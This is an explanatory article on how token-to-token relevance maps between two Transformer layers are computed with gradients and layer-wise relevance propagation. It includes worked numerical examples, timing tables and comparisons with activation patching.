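# Token-to-token relevance circuits between two layers of a Transformer: how they are computed and how to read them

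## Background: hidden states, attention and relevance scores

A token-to-token relevance circuit is a diagram of how credit for one output of a language model passes between two layers of the network. Its arrows run from token positions at an earlier layer to token positions at a later one. Each arrow is labelled with the share of the output that a backward calculation traces along it. Researchers use these diagrams to find which parts of a prompt pushed a model towards a particular word, and at what depth in the network. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used them in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* to study open models' mistakes on standard benchmarks, including one whose prompts averaged more than 12,000 tokens.

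### From tokens to logits

Most language models that generate text are decoder-only Transformers. These neural networks take in a sequence and predict what comes next, and each position in the sequence draws only on itself and earlier positions. Given the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", the model first splits it into tokens, the words and word pieces of its vocabulary. Here each word can count as one token, so "Can" has position 1 and "from" has position 6. The model then uses a lookup table to turn each token into a vector, called its embedding. These vectors contain hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones, according to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

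The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer outputs one updated vector for every position. That vector is the position's hidden state at that layer. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so this six-token prompt would produce 576 hidden states in addition to the six embeddings.

A position keeps the same index in every layer, but the information the model stores there changes. At the input, the vector at position 5 encodes little beyond the word "dog". By layer 20, it may also encode that someone wants the dog stopped. An arrow that leaves position 5 at layer 20 therefore starts from whatever the vector encodes by then, and the label "dog" only identifies the position.

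Each layer changes a hidden state by adding to it. The running total at a position, the embedding plus the output of every layer so far, is called the residual stream. As Elhage and colleagues point out, what a layer adds stays in the total unless a later layer adds its negative. Much of the hidden state at position 5 in one layer is therefore carried over from position 5 in the layer before, so a strong arrow from a position to itself is to be expected.

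Each layer adds two vectors to the residual stream at every position. The first comes from the attention block, a set of heads that work in parallel. A head at position 6 compares a query vector, computed from the hidden state there, with a key vector at each of positions 1 to 6. It turns the results into positive weights that sum to one, uses these weights to average a third set of vectors, the values, and adds a transformed version of the average at position 6. The second comes from the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that the layer applies to every position separately. A normalisation step before each block usually rescales the vector at each position independently.

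Attention is therefore the only step that moves information between positions, while MLPs work within a position. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) also starts from this distinction. Any information about "dog" that reaches position 6 gets there through an attention head. No arrow can run from a later position to an earlier one. If the two layers are several layers apart, one arrow from "stop" to "from" may combine a direct transfer with a relay through "dog".

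The model multiplies the final hidden state at the last position, position 6, by the unembedding matrix. This gives each vocabulary token a number called its logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. The logit of "barking" is the dot product of that hidden state with the unembedding vector for "barking". Because this product uses only the hidden state at position 6, all the relevance for the prediction is at that position in the last layer. Other positions receive relevance only as we trace it down through the layers.

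Some recent models differ from this design. DeepSeek-AI's report on its own model family, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes a residual stream widened into several parallel streams that mix from layer to layer, and attention that reads compressed entries instead of one entry per token. One could probably still build a relevance map in such a model by treating the parallel streams at a position as one long vector. But Tan and colleagues' notation assumes the simpler design, and so does everything below.

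### Choosing the score to explain

A backward calculation has to start from a single number, the explained score. Explaining the logit of the chosen token, the obvious candidate, often doesn't show why the model preferred that token to other plausible ones. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) demonstrates this with the prompt above, which GPT-2 continues with "barking". Standard methods that explain this choice on its own tend to attribute it mostly to "from", the token just before the prediction. "From" rules out any verb without "-ing", but it doesn't explain why the model chose "barking" over "crying" or "walking".

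The remedy is to explain a contrastive score, which is the logit of the chosen token minus the logit of a named alternative. With "crying" as the alternative, "dog" is the word that favours "barking". With the same prompt and prediction but "walking" as the alternative, it is "stop", presumably because people more often want to stop something unpleasant.

Suppose "from" contributes 4.0 to the logit of "barking" and 3.9 to that of "crying", while "dog" contributes 1.5 and 0.2. "From" therefore contributes more than "dog" to the "barking" logit. But the derivative of a difference is the difference of the derivatives, so when the "crying" logit is subtracted from the "barking" logit, "from" contributes only 0.1 to the result and "dog" contributes 1.3.

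Yin and Neubig also tested the idea on BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which changing one word makes the sentence ungrammatical ("Katherine can't help herself" against "himself"). Grammar determines which earlier word should matter, here "Katherine". Across GPT-2 and the similar GPT-Neo, contrastive scores generally matched that word better than plain scores, which did not always beat random numbers. For most methods, the gain grew with the distance between the evidence and the prediction. The test assumes that the model relies on the word that grammar picks out, so it measures how sensible an explanation looks more than how accurately it describes the computation. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) also uses a contrastive score, the logit difference between two forms of a verb.

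For debugging, it is natural to contrast the wrong token a model produced with the right one. Positive relevance then supports the wrong token, and negative relevance supports the right one. Tan and colleagues set two strict conditions on such pairs: substituting the alternative had to correct the answer, and the logit gap had to exceed 1, meaning the wrong token was more than 2.7 times as probable as the right one. Between 17% and 41% of failures qualified, depending on the benchmark. Looser conditions would admit more cases, but a good alternative is not always available.

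A contrastive score discards whatever the two tokens have in common. To find out why GPT-2 produced an "-ing" form at all, one can use the single logit or contrast "barking" with "bark".

### Gradient times input

The next ingredient is a rule for dividing a score among the quantities that produced it. The simplest is gradient times input: multiply each quantity by the derivative of the score with respect to it. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate it with two investments, x₁ and x₂, that determine a person's capital in ten years:

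C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂

Let x₁ be $100,000 and x₂ be $1,000, so that C is $115,000. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar would add far more to C in the second investment. Multiplying each derivative by the amount invested gives $105,000 and $10,000, which are the two investments' contributions to the investor's final capital. The first investment contributes far more. Relevance likewise measures how much the values in this run contributed to the score, so a hidden state may have little relevance even if the score is highly sensitive to it.

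In this example, the two contributions add up to the total because the function is linear and is zero when both inputs are zero. For other functions, the rule is a first-order approximation. It keeps the linear terms of the change in output between an all-zero input and the actual input, and drops the rest (*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, 2023).

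The dropped terms can be large. For example, f = x₁·x₂ equals 6 when x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 2. Its derivatives are 2 and 3, so gradient times input assigns 6 to each variable and 12 in total, twice the function's value. Each 6 makes sense by itself, since setting either variable to zero would remove the whole output, but the two scores don't work as shares of one total. Attention contains many such products, because a head multiplies weights by value vectors and computes both from hidden states. This problem is a large part of the reason for layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a family of modified backward rules that aim for conservation, meaning that the total relevance stays the same from one step to the next.

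A hidden state is a vector, so its relevance is computed by applying the rule to each entry and summing the products. This gives one signed number per position and layer. The relevance of the final hidden state exactly equals the explained score if we treat the last normalisation as a fixed rescaling, because the score is then a dot product with that state.

### The relevance map and its neighbours

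A relevance map connects these numbers across two layers, a source layer s and a later target layer t. A backward pass from the explained score gives each hidden state at layer t its relevance, and the map records how much of that relevance traces back to each hidden state at layer s. The map is a table A with one row per target position and one column per source position, where A(j,i) is the relevance passed from target position j back to source position i. For the dog prompt, the table has 36 entries, 15 of which must be zero because no position receives information from a later one. If A(6,5) were 1.3, then 1.3 logits of the relevance at "from" in layer t would trace back to the hidden state at "dog" in layer s. Each entry is an edge, and the edges that remain after pruning make up the relevance circuit.

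An attention map, like a relevance map, is a square table of positions against positions. It holds the weights that one head in one layer gives to each position it reads. The weights are never negative, each row sums to one, and the table doesn't depend on which output one wants to explain. BERT-base has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it produces 144 attention maps for a single sentence. A single relevance map covers all the heads, the MLPs and the residual stream between its two layers.

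Attention weights also don't reflect the size of the value vectors, so a head that puts a weight of 0.6 on a value vector close to zero transfers almost nothing. *LIG* (Suzuki, Hino and Murata, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which randomising the attention scores barely changed a model's accuracy. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers generally regard raw attention weights as unfaithful explanations of what a model does.

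Input attribution gives one score per input token, and people usually display it by colouring the prompt. Under gradient times input, the map's column for source position i adds up to the relevance of the hidden state at i, so when the source layer is the embedding layer, the column totals are the input attribution. The totals could show that "dog" had a relevance of 1.3, but not whether that relevance had already moved to position 6 by layer t or was still at position 5.

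A causal circuit is a set of model parts and connections that interventions have shown to produce a behaviour. The usual intervention is patching, which replaces an activation with its value from another run. *RelP*, a paper on faster circuit discovery, describes patching as a standard method that requires a lot of computation. Patching also often needs a pair of matched prompts, which Tan and colleagues found hard to construct for real failures. A relevance map, by contrast, needs one prompt and leaves the model's activations unchanged, so it can suggest what changing a hidden state would do but doesn't test it.

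The terms in this field are not standardised. Arras and colleagues say they use relevance, contribution, attribution and importance score interchangeably. Tan and colleagues call the table a "token-to-token interaction matrix" and the diagram an "attribution graph". "Attribution graph" is a common term, but it is best known for a different kind of graph, described in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). The nodes in that graph are mostly features, which are sparse and often interpretable components that a separately trained network extracts, so one position at one layer can contribute many nodes. The tools that the AI company Anthropic released with *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) produce graphs under the same name.

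Papers differ in what they mean by "relevance", "token-to-token" and "circuit". *DeCo* (2024), which concerns models that take both images and text, builds a "relevance map", which can also link any two layers, from attention maps and their gradients. Suzuki and colleagues compute "token-to-token contributions" across a single layer by measuring how far each input position moves the output vector at another position, without using an output score. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* extracts circuits from a single forward pass, without interventions such as patching, though it describes their components as causal for where the model attends. A reader therefore has to check what a diagram's nodes stand for and which score, if any, its arrows divide, rather than rely on its label.

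## Computing the map from one output score

One backward pass from the explained score gives the relevance of every hidden state, but not the edges between them, because the gradient at each position in the source layer is a sum of contributions from all the target positions that depend on it. Tan and colleagues recover the separate contributions by running a further backward pass for each target position.

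### From gradients to edges

Let h_s(i) be the hidden state at position i of the source layer and h_t(j) the hidden state at position j of the target layer. The procedure is as follows:

1. Run the model on the prompt and back-propagate the explained score. At every target position j, store the gradient g(j), which is the derivative of the score with respect to h_t(j).
2. Pick one target position j. Treat g(j) as a list of constants and form the dot product h_t(j)·g(j), which is a single number.
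3. Back-propagate that number from layer t to layer s. This gives its derivative with respect to every source state.
4. At each source position i, multiply the entries of h_s(i) by the matching derivatives and add up the products. The total is A(j,i).

As a formula, with g(j) constant:

A(j,i) = h_s(i) · ∂[h_t(j)·g(j)] / ∂h_s(i)

Running steps 2 to 4 once fills row j of the map, and repeating them for every j completes it. Tan and colleagues use modified gradients throughout, for reasons the next section explains, but the procedure would be the same with ordinary gradients.

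Step 2 uses a dot product because automatic differentiation, the software that computes gradients, has to start from a single number, and h_t(j) is a vector. Differentiating each entry of the vector separately would take 1,000 passes for a state with 1,000 entries, and the entries would still need to be weighted by how much they matter. The dot product weights them by the gradient g(j), so an entry that has no effect on the explained score gets a weight of zero, however strongly it depends on the source layer.

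The dot product is also the relevance of h_t(j), so each further pass uses the relevance of one target state as the score to explain.

Treating g(j) as constant restricts row j to what happens between the two layers. The gradient at position j depends on how the layers above t use h_t(j), and therefore on the hidden states at other positions, including later ones. If the software also differentiated g(j), the result would contain second derivatives of the score, and positions after j could receive non-zero entries in row j.

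Tools whose nodes are features instead of hidden states use the same scheme. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) runs one backward pass from each target feature and collects the results in a matrix. The input to a feature is already a single number, so it doesn't need the dot product.

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) had already adapted LRP to translation Transformers in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, to measure the relevance of any neuron u for any later neuron v. They compute this recursively by multiplying u's share of z's value by the relevance of z for v, for every neuron z that u feeds directly, and adding up the results. A relevance map applies the same idea to whole hidden states and uses a gradient to weight the entries at the target end.

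Voita and colleagues used their rule to rank attention heads by their contribution to the top logit, and found that a few heads in each layer dominated. They then removed heads using a method that didn't involve LRP. Removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads from an English–Russian model lowered its BLEU, a standard translation score, by only 0.15 points. The heads with recognisable functions, which LRP had tended to rank highly, were removed last. This is decent evidence for the head ranking, but it doesn't test relevance between positions.

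### Entries that must be zero

No position receives information from a later one, so the derivative in step 3 is exactly zero wherever i comes after j, which is everywhere above the map's diagonal. A non-zero entry there means the code has a bug, such as a missing attention mask.

If t is the last layer, all the relevance is at the last position, so g(j) is zero everywhere else and only the last row of the map has non-zero entries. That row repeats the relevance of each source state, which the first backward pass already gives. Learning about routes therefore requires a target layer below the last.

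### Three positions by hand

A small example shows the whole calculation. Take three positions with two-dimensional hidden states, and let the source states be (2, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Each target state is the source state at the same position plus a weighted average of the source states, using these fixed weights:

- position 1: [1, 0, 0]
- position 2: [0.5, 0.5, 0]
- position 3: [0.5, 0.25, 0.25]

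This is roughly a layer with one attention head, a residual stream and no MLP. The target states are (4, 0), (1, 1.5) and (2.25, 1.5). Suppose the first backward pass gave the gradients g(1) = (0, 0), g(2) = (1, −1) and g(3) = (1, 1).

Start with row 2. The target state at position 2 contains half of source state 1. It contains source state 2 one and a half times, once through the residual stream and half through the average. So:

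A(2,1) = 0.5 × (2, 0)·(1, −1) = 1

A(2,2) = 1.5 × (0, 1)·(1, −1) = −1.5

In row 3, the multipliers are 0.5, 0.25 and 1.25, and the entries are 1, 0.25 and 2.5. Row 1 is zero because its gradient is zero.

| | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Row sum | Relevance of target state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Target 2 | 1 | −1.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Target 3 | 1 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
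| Column sum | 2 | −1.25 | 2.5 | 3.25 | 3.25 |

Position 1 has no relevance in the target layer, but its source state has a relevance of 2 because positions 2 and 3 each received information from it. Position 3 attends to positions 2 and 3 with the same weight, 0.25, but the relevance on the two edges differs by a factor of ten. Most of that difference comes from the residual stream, which contributes 2 of the 2.5 on the edge from position 3 to itself.

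Summing over dimensions in step 4 can also hide contributions that cancel. A source state of (1, 1) and a gradient of (1, −1) give products of 1 and −1, which sum to an edge of zero even though both dimensions matter to the score. Keeping the products separate gives a vector for each edge. Tan and colleagues suggest doing this only for parts of a circuit that already look important, since a full map at that level often takes too many computing resources for long prompts.

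### Filling many rows in one pass

Computing a map naively takes n backward passes for a prompt of n tokens. On the longest of Tan and colleagues' benchmarks, that would mean over 12,000 passes for each pair of layers.

They reduce the number of backward passes by using the batch dimension, which normally lets a GPU process several prompts at once. They make B identical copies of the source-layer states and run all of them up to layer t. In each copy they then insert the stored gradient g(j) of a different target position j, with zeros at all the other positions. This has the same effect as forming the dot product h_t(j)·g(j), because its derivative with respect to h_t(j) is g(j). The copies don't interact, so a single backward pass returns B separate results, each of which becomes a row of the map. The full map takes n/B passes, rounded up, instead of n.

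In the three-position example, two copies are enough, one with (1, −1) at position 2 and the other with (1, 1) at position 3. One pass fills both rows.

Tan and colleagues credit the batching idea to Hanna and colleagues. The code for their paper, Microsoft's *Debug-XAI*, lists batching as the core contribution to the method and uses backward rules from an existing library.

They timed the procedure on one NVIDIA A100 GPU with Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model with 28 layers. The times are in seconds:

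| Tokens in prompt | B = 1 | B = 4 | B = 8 | B = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 252 | 1.26 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| 754 | 2.63 | 1.02 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| 1,508 | 6.23 | 3.08 | 2.67 | 3.45 |

For the shortest prompt, a batch of 16 is 13 times faster than single passes. At 1,508 tokens, the largest speedup is a factor of 2.3, at B = 8, and B = 16 is slower. B = 16 needs 95 passes instead of 189, but each takes about 36 milliseconds instead of 14. Eight copies of a long prompt presumably already keep the GPU fully busy, so adding more saves no time. Memory use rises in proportion to B, from 89 MB for single passes to 649 MB at B = 8 and 1,290 MB at B = 16, so it makes sense to try a few batch sizes on a prompt of typical length before starting a large run.

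These times seem to be for a single pair of layers, since 6.23 seconds over 1,508 passes is only about 4 milliseconds per pass. If so, tracing all 28 layers one at a time would take about 75 seconds at B = 8.

Batching doesn't change how the computing time grows with prompt length. Doubling the prompt from 754 to 1,508 tokens at B = 8 multiplies the time by about 3.5, because there are twice as many rows to fill and every pass covers twice as many positions. Even if the time grew only quadratically from there, a prompt of 12,374 tokens, the average on the longest benchmark, would take about three minutes per pair of layers on this small model. The full table would have 153 million entries, about half of them zero. Tan and colleagues save some of this work by skipping target positions with negligible relevance.

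The computation takes longer on larger models. In a separate set of timings at B = 8, the 1,508-token prompt took 2.41 seconds on the 0.6B model and 13.33 seconds on the 8B model. Tan and colleagues describe the growth as roughly proportional to model size, but in these timings the 8B model took only 5.5 times as long with 13 times as many parameters.

Each pass covers only the layers between s and t, so maps between adjacent layers take the least computation. Microsoft's tool computes and stores a map for every adjacent pair, so users can adjust the display without recomputing the maps. The tool can also split a layer between its attention block and its MLP. A map across the MLP half should have nonzero entries only on the diagonal, since MLPs don't move information between positions.

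### What the columns add up to

The background section relied on the fact that each column of the map adds up to the relevance of its source state. To see why this holds, let J(j,i) be the matrix of derivatives of h_t(j) with respect to h_s(i), as computed by whatever backward rules are in use. An edge is then:

A(j,i) = g(j) · J(j,i) h_s(i)

By the chain rule, the gradient of the explained score at source position i is the sum over all j of J(j,i)ᵀ g(j). Taking the dot product with h_s(i) gives the relevance of that source state:

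R_s(i) = Σ_j g(j) · J(j,i) h_s(i) = Σ_j A(j,i)

In the example, continuing the first backward pass to the source layer gives gradients of (1, 0), (1.75, −1.25) and (1.25, 1.25). Their dot products with the source states are 2, −1.25 and 2.5, which match the column sums.

The argument also holds for nonlinear models and modified gradients. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026), which applies LRP to forecasting models, describes the method as a single chain of derivative products with local changes at certain layers. The sums agree as long as the first pass and the later passes make the same changes. The argument also requires every route from layer s to the output to pass through the hidden states at layer t. This is true of the standard design, because a hidden state is the whole residual stream at its position. It would not be true if the target were only the attention block's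 output, because the residual stream would then carry information around it.

The column check is therefore a good test of the code. If the sums differ by more than rounding error, some target positions may be missing, or the modified gradients may have been on for one pass and off for another. But passing the check is little evidence that the explanation is good, since even absurd backward rules would pass if applied consistently.

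### What the rows add up to

The row check is more demanding. Ideally, the edges into a target state would account for all of its relevance, so that row j added up to h_t(j)·g(j). What the row actually adds up to is:

Σ_i A(j,i) = g(j) · Σ_i J(j,i) h_s(i)

The row's sum is certain to equal the target's relevance only if h_t(j) equals the sum of the terms J(j,i) h_s(i). This requires the backward rules to treat the step from s to t as linear, with no constant added. If h_t(j) also includes a constant b(j), the row's sum falls short of the target's relevance by g(j)·b(j).

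The example passes the check because its weights are fixed and it has no bias. Suppose we now add a bias of (0.5, −0.5) to every target state and keep the source states, weights and gradients the same. The derivatives don't change, so every entry of the map stays the same and row 2 still sums to −0.5. But the target state at position 2 is now (1.5, 1), and its relevance is 0.5. The difference between the relevance and the row sum is 1, which is the dot product of the bias with g(2). Someone who looked only at the edges would conclude that position 2 counts against the explained score, even though its relevance is positive.

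Row 3 still matches because the dot product of the bias and g(3) is zero. One matching row therefore doesn't guarantee that the others match. The column sums still equal the source relevances, so the column check can't detect the problem.

A model can produce such gaps without any bias parameters. For the product x₁·x₂ in the background section, gradient times input gave 12 where the function's value was 6. Near that point the function is approximately 2x₁ + 3x₂ − 6, and the −6 acts as a bias. Ordinary gradients rely on this kind of linear approximation for every curved function in a model. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) found that the attention heads and normalisation layers cause plain gradient times input to fail to conserve relevance in Transformers, and proposed special rules for both.

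Modified rules don't always close the gap. Tan and colleagues use a variant of LRP called AttnLRP, which also passes relevance back through the softmax that produces the attention weights. Arras and colleagues point out that a softmax gives non-zero outputs even when all its inputs are zero, so it behaves like a layer with a bias, and this rule doesn't conserve relevance. We should therefore expect some row gaps in Tan and colleagues' maps, and if a model gives too little relevance to one token, the missing amount doesn't necessarily go to another.

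LRP variants that treat the attention weights as constants allow a strict test of the rows. Arras and colleagues note that the input relevances add up to the logit only if every bias in the model is zero, and that this can be used to check an implementation. One sets the biases to zero, runs the calculation and compares the summed relevances with the logit. The same test should work on each row of a relevance map, and any remaining gap would point to an error in the backward rules.

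Such tests are worth running because a map can look reasonable even when its totals are badly wrong. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) applied existing LRP rules to five image models containing operations that the rules didn't cover. The relevance either fell to exactly zero deep in the network or grew several times too large. The heat maps still highlighted the right objects, since a map has a brightest point whatever its total.

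The first backward pass already gives the total gap between two layers, which is the difference between their summed relevances. In the example with the bias, the gap is 4.25 − 3.25 = 1. The rows show that the whole gap is at position 2, and they would reveal gaps of opposite sign that cancel in the total.

Tan and colleagues report a related quantity, "self bias", which they describe as the relevance of the prediction position that no incoming edge accounts for. However, their formula subtracts only the edges from other positions, so self bias still includes the edge from the position to itself. For position 2 in the example with the bias, the formula gives 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, which is the sum of a self-edge of −1.5 and a row gap of 1.

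In 23 failures of Qwen3-0.6B, they found that self bias made up about 0.73 of the prediction position's relevance in the early layers, leaving out the first token's contribution, and about half in later ones. They conclude that biases tied to the position dominate the early layers. But a position that carries its own state forward in the residual stream would also produce a high figure. Telling the two apart would require reporting the self-edge and the row gap separately.

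## The backward rules that decide what counts as relevance

The procedure for filling a relevance map works with any backward rules, but the rules largely determine which arrows appear. With ordinary gradients, almost every arrow between different positions in adjacent layers would disappear. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) avoids this by changing how the backward pass treats a few operations.

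### Where plain gradients go wrong

Summed over all inputs, gradient times input measures how much a function's output changes, to first order, when every input grows by the same small percentage. If the inputs grow by 1%, a linear function with no constant also grows by 1%, so the contributions add up to the output. A product of two inputs grows by about 2%, so the contributions add up to twice the output, as they did for x₁·x₂ in the background section. A normalisation step divides a vector by its own size, so its output doesn't change and the contributions add up to almost nothing.

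RMSNorm, a common form of normalisation, divides each entry of a vector by g(x) = √(V + ε). Here V is the mean of the squared entries, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The share of the relevance that plain gradient times input passes through this step is

ε / (V + ε)

With V = 1 and ε = 0.000001, that is about one millionth. The constant term of the linear approximation absorbs the rest. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) explains this for LayerNorm, which is similar.

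In most current language models, an attention block normalises every hidden state before reading it. So between adjacent layers, anything that position i sends to a different position j has passed through the normalisation at i. Making h_s(i) 1% larger would therefore leave h_t(j) almost unchanged, and the edge A(j,i) is close to zero whatever the attention heads do, which defeats the purpose of a relevance map. Over several layers the edges needn't vanish, but they then measure the effect of enlarging a hidden state relative to what the layers in between add to it.

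The gradient in deep networks can also be noisy, changing erratically between nearly identical inputs, which researchers call gradient shattering. Achtibat and colleagues saw much more of this noise in image models than in language models, so the systematic errors above are probably a bigger problem than noise in language models.

Plain gradient times input ranks tokens poorly. Achtibat and colleagues replaced input tokens one at a time, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least relevant, and measured the gap between the two curves of the model's output, where a larger gap means a better ranking. For Llama 2-7B predicting text from Wikipedia, gradient times input scored 0.18 and a random ranking scored −0.07, each with a margin of 0.13. AttnLRP, their version of LRP, scored 10.93.

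### The rules for ordinary layers

An LRP rule divides the relevance R of an operation's outputs among its inputs. Most of the rules need only a stop-gradient, which tells the software to use a quantity's value as normal but treat it as a constant when differentiating. The table writes this as const(...). Stop-gradients don't change the model's outputs.

| Operation | Relevance rule | What the code computes | Keeps the total? |
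|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layer: z_j = Σ_i x_i·w_ij + b_j | R(x_i) = Σ_j (x_i·w_ij / z_j)·R(z_j) | The usual formula | Yes, apart from the bias b_j |
| Normalisation: y_k = x_k / g(x) | R(x_k) = R(y_k) | x_k / const(g(x)) | Yes |
| Activation function: y = f(x) | R(x) = R(y) | x · const(f(x)/x) | Yes |
| Product: y = a·b | R(a) = R(b) = R(y)/2 | ½·a·b + const(½·a·b) | Yes |

The rule for linear layers divides an output's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. If two inputs contribute 3 and 1 to an output of 4, and that output has a relevance of 8, they receive 6 and 2. A bias also takes a share, which is not passed to earlier layers. When large contributions nearly cancel, their sum z_j is close to zero and the shares become very large, so many implementations add a small constant to z_j before dividing by it. For image models, but not language models, Achtibat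 and colleagues use a variant that reduces noise by giving extra weight to positive contributions.

Freezing the denominator turns normalisation into a fixed rescaling. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, which is already a linear operation, and adds a learned offset, which acts as another bias.

Qwen and Llama models use SiLU as the activation function in their MLPs. SiLU multiplies x by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on x. At x = 2, the multiplier is 0.88 and the output is 1.76, but the slope is 1.09, so plain gradient times input gives 2.18, which is too high. Near x = −1.28, the curve reaches its minimum and the slope is zero, so plain gradient times input gives no relevance even though the output is −0.28. With the multiplier frozen, the relevance equals the output in both cases.

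The product rule matters for gated MLPs, which multiply the output of an activation function by a second set of values. In the background section's example, x₁·x₂ = 6, the rule assigns 3 to each factor, while plain gradients assign 6 to each. Achtibat and colleagues justify the equal split with Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over every order of adding the factors, with absent factors set to zero. The first factor added contributes 0 and the second contributes 6, so each factor's average is 3.

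### Why a modified gradient is enough

The third column of the table works because a backward pass through the altered code, followed by multiplication by the activations, gives exactly the relevance in the second column. Arras and colleagues prove this for each rule. For a linear layer, let d_j be the derivative of the explained score with respect to z_j, and suppose that z_j already has the right relevance:

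R(z_j) = z_j·d_j

By the chain rule, the derivative with respect to x_i is Σ_j w_ij·d_j. Multiplying by x_i gives

R(x_i) = Σ_j x_i·w_ij·d_j = Σ_j (x_i·w_ij / z_j)·R(z_j)

which is the LRP rule. The gradient version never divides by z_j, so it needs no stabilising constant. For a product, the altered code has a derivative of ½·b·d with respect to a, where d is the derivative of the score with respect to y. Multiplying by a gives ½·y·d, half the relevance of y.

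This equivalence lets the map procedure use ordinary automatic differentiation, and it also saves time. Across 1,000 sentences, Arras and colleagues' implementation of AttnLRP was typically 1.8 to 2 times as fast as the original library on BERT-base and 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast on Llama-3.2-1B.

### Two ways to treat attention

An attention head's output at position j is a weighted sum of value vectors:

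o(j) = Σ_i a(j,i)·v(i)

The model computes both the weights a(j,i) and the values v(i) from hidden states, so it isn't obvious which of them should receive the relevance.

CP-LRP, the version of LRP in *XAI for Transformers*, assigns all the relevance to the values. In code, this means replacing the attention weight a(j,i) with const(a(j,i)). The queries and keys that determined the weights receive no relevance, and the total relevance stays the same.

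AttnLRP applies the product rule instead, so the values receive half the relevance and the weights receive the other half. It then sends the weights' half back through the softmax. For a given target position, let x_i be the number that the softmax converts into the weight a_i. The rule is

R(x_i) = x_i·(R(a_i) − a_i·Σ_k R(a_k))

This is ordinary gradient times input for the softmax. Each x_i is a product of a query and a key, so AttnLRP splits its relevance equally between the query at position j and the key at position i.

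Suppose a head at position 3 reads positions 1 and 2, with softmax inputs of 1 and 0. The weights are then 0.73 and 0.27. Let the values be single numbers, 2 and 1, and let the explained score be the head's output, 1.73. The two methods divide it as follows:

| | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| Position 1, through its value | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| Position 2, through its value | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Position 1, through its key | 0 | 0.05 |
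| Position 3, through its query | 0 | 0.05 |
| Absorbed by the softmax | 0 | 0.77 |

CP-LRP passes on the full 1.73, while AttnLRP passes on only 0.96. AttnLRP also adds a little to the edge from position 3 to itself, because the query comes from position 3.

Achtibat and colleagues assign the missing 0.77 to the softmax's bias and count it as preserved. Spreading the bias's share over the inputs would make the total match, but it could give relevance to an input that equals zero. At the next step, the linear rule would divide that relevance by zero, or by a tiny stabilising constant, making the relevance values numerically unstable.

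In a relevance map, a CP-LRP edge covers only the content a position supplied. An AttnLRP edge also includes some credit for attracting attention, combined with the credit for content in a single number. The section on misleading edges covers what freezing the attention weights hides.

### A linear model for one prompt

Under CP-LRP's rules, the output of every operation in the network, apart from biases, equals its modified derivative matrix times its input. This also holds for chains of operations, since if y = J₁x and z = J₂y, then z = J₂J₁x. So for one prompt, the frozen model between any two layers is exactly a linear function plus constants. Gated products also fit this form, because one can write a·b as ½·const(b)·a + ½·const(a)·b, which has the same value and derivatives as the code in the table.

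A first-order attribution of a linear function has no approximation error. If an edge has a relevance of 1.3, cutting it in the frozen model lowers the explained score by exactly 1.3, and halving the value it carries lowers the score by 0.65. Cutting two edges that enter the same layer lowers the score by the sum of their relevances, because their effects don't interact in a linear model.

The map is still not exact for the real model, which would recompute its attention weights, denominators and activation functions after any change. A different prompt also gives a different linear function. But the arithmetic within the frozen model is exact, so any disagreement with an experiment on the real model must come from what the rules hold fixed. AttnLRP doesn't allow this inference, because its softmax rule is itself an approximation.

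### Do the rules improve on gradients?

Patching can check this directly. *RelP* used 100 pairs of prompts from the indirect object identification task, in which a model has to complete sentences such as "Then, Tom and Anna went to the park. Tom gave a ball to". The second prompt in each pair swaps the roles of the two names. *RelP* patched activations from the second prompt into the first, measured how the difference between the two names' logits changed, and compared these effects with two estimates that take less compute. Attribution patching multiplies the change in an activation by the ordinary gradient. Relevance patching, the paper's own method, replaces that gradient with the modified one from LRP.

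The table gives the correlation of each estimate with the real patching effects, for six of the eight models.

| Model | Residual stream: gradient / LRP | Attention outputs: gradient / LRP | MLP outputs: gradient / LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.96 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 / 0.87 | 0.88 / 0.90 | 0.50 / 0.95 |
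| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.68 / 0.92 | 0.93 / 0.97 | 0.72 / 0.98 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.62 |

LRP did better on the residual stream and the MLP outputs in all eight models. The residual-stream column matters most here because a map's edges connect residual-stream states. The weak results on Qwen2-7B are a concern because that was the largest model tested, and it is still small by current standards.

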